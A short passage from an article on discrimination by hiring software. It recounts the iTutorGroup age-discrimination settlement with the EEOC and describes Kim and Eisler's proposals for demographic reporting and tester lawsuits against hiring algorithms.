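A case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup went better for the applicants, largely by luck. The company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 and over and men aged 60 and over. One applicant discovered this when she reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. The EEOC sued, and in 2023 the company settled for $365,000, an average of less than $1,825 for each of the more than 200 rejected applicants. Few people reapply with a false date of birth, and software that used gaps in work history instead of age would have been much harder to catch this way.

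Kim and Eisler want to make such discoveries routine. They propose that employers report how applicants of each race and sex fare under their algorithms, in filings modeled on the yearly workforce reports that the EEOC now wants to end. They would also give regulators a right to see such figures, though the current federal regulators seem unlikely to use it. Their most practical suggestion is to let organizations test hiring software with invented applicants and sue over what they find. The Supreme Court has allowed a similar method in housing since 1982, when it held that a Black tester who was falsely told that no apartments were available could sue even though she did not intend to rent one. Extending the method to hiring software would require courts to accept that a tester who never wanted the job can sue, but it would not require a new definition of discrimination.
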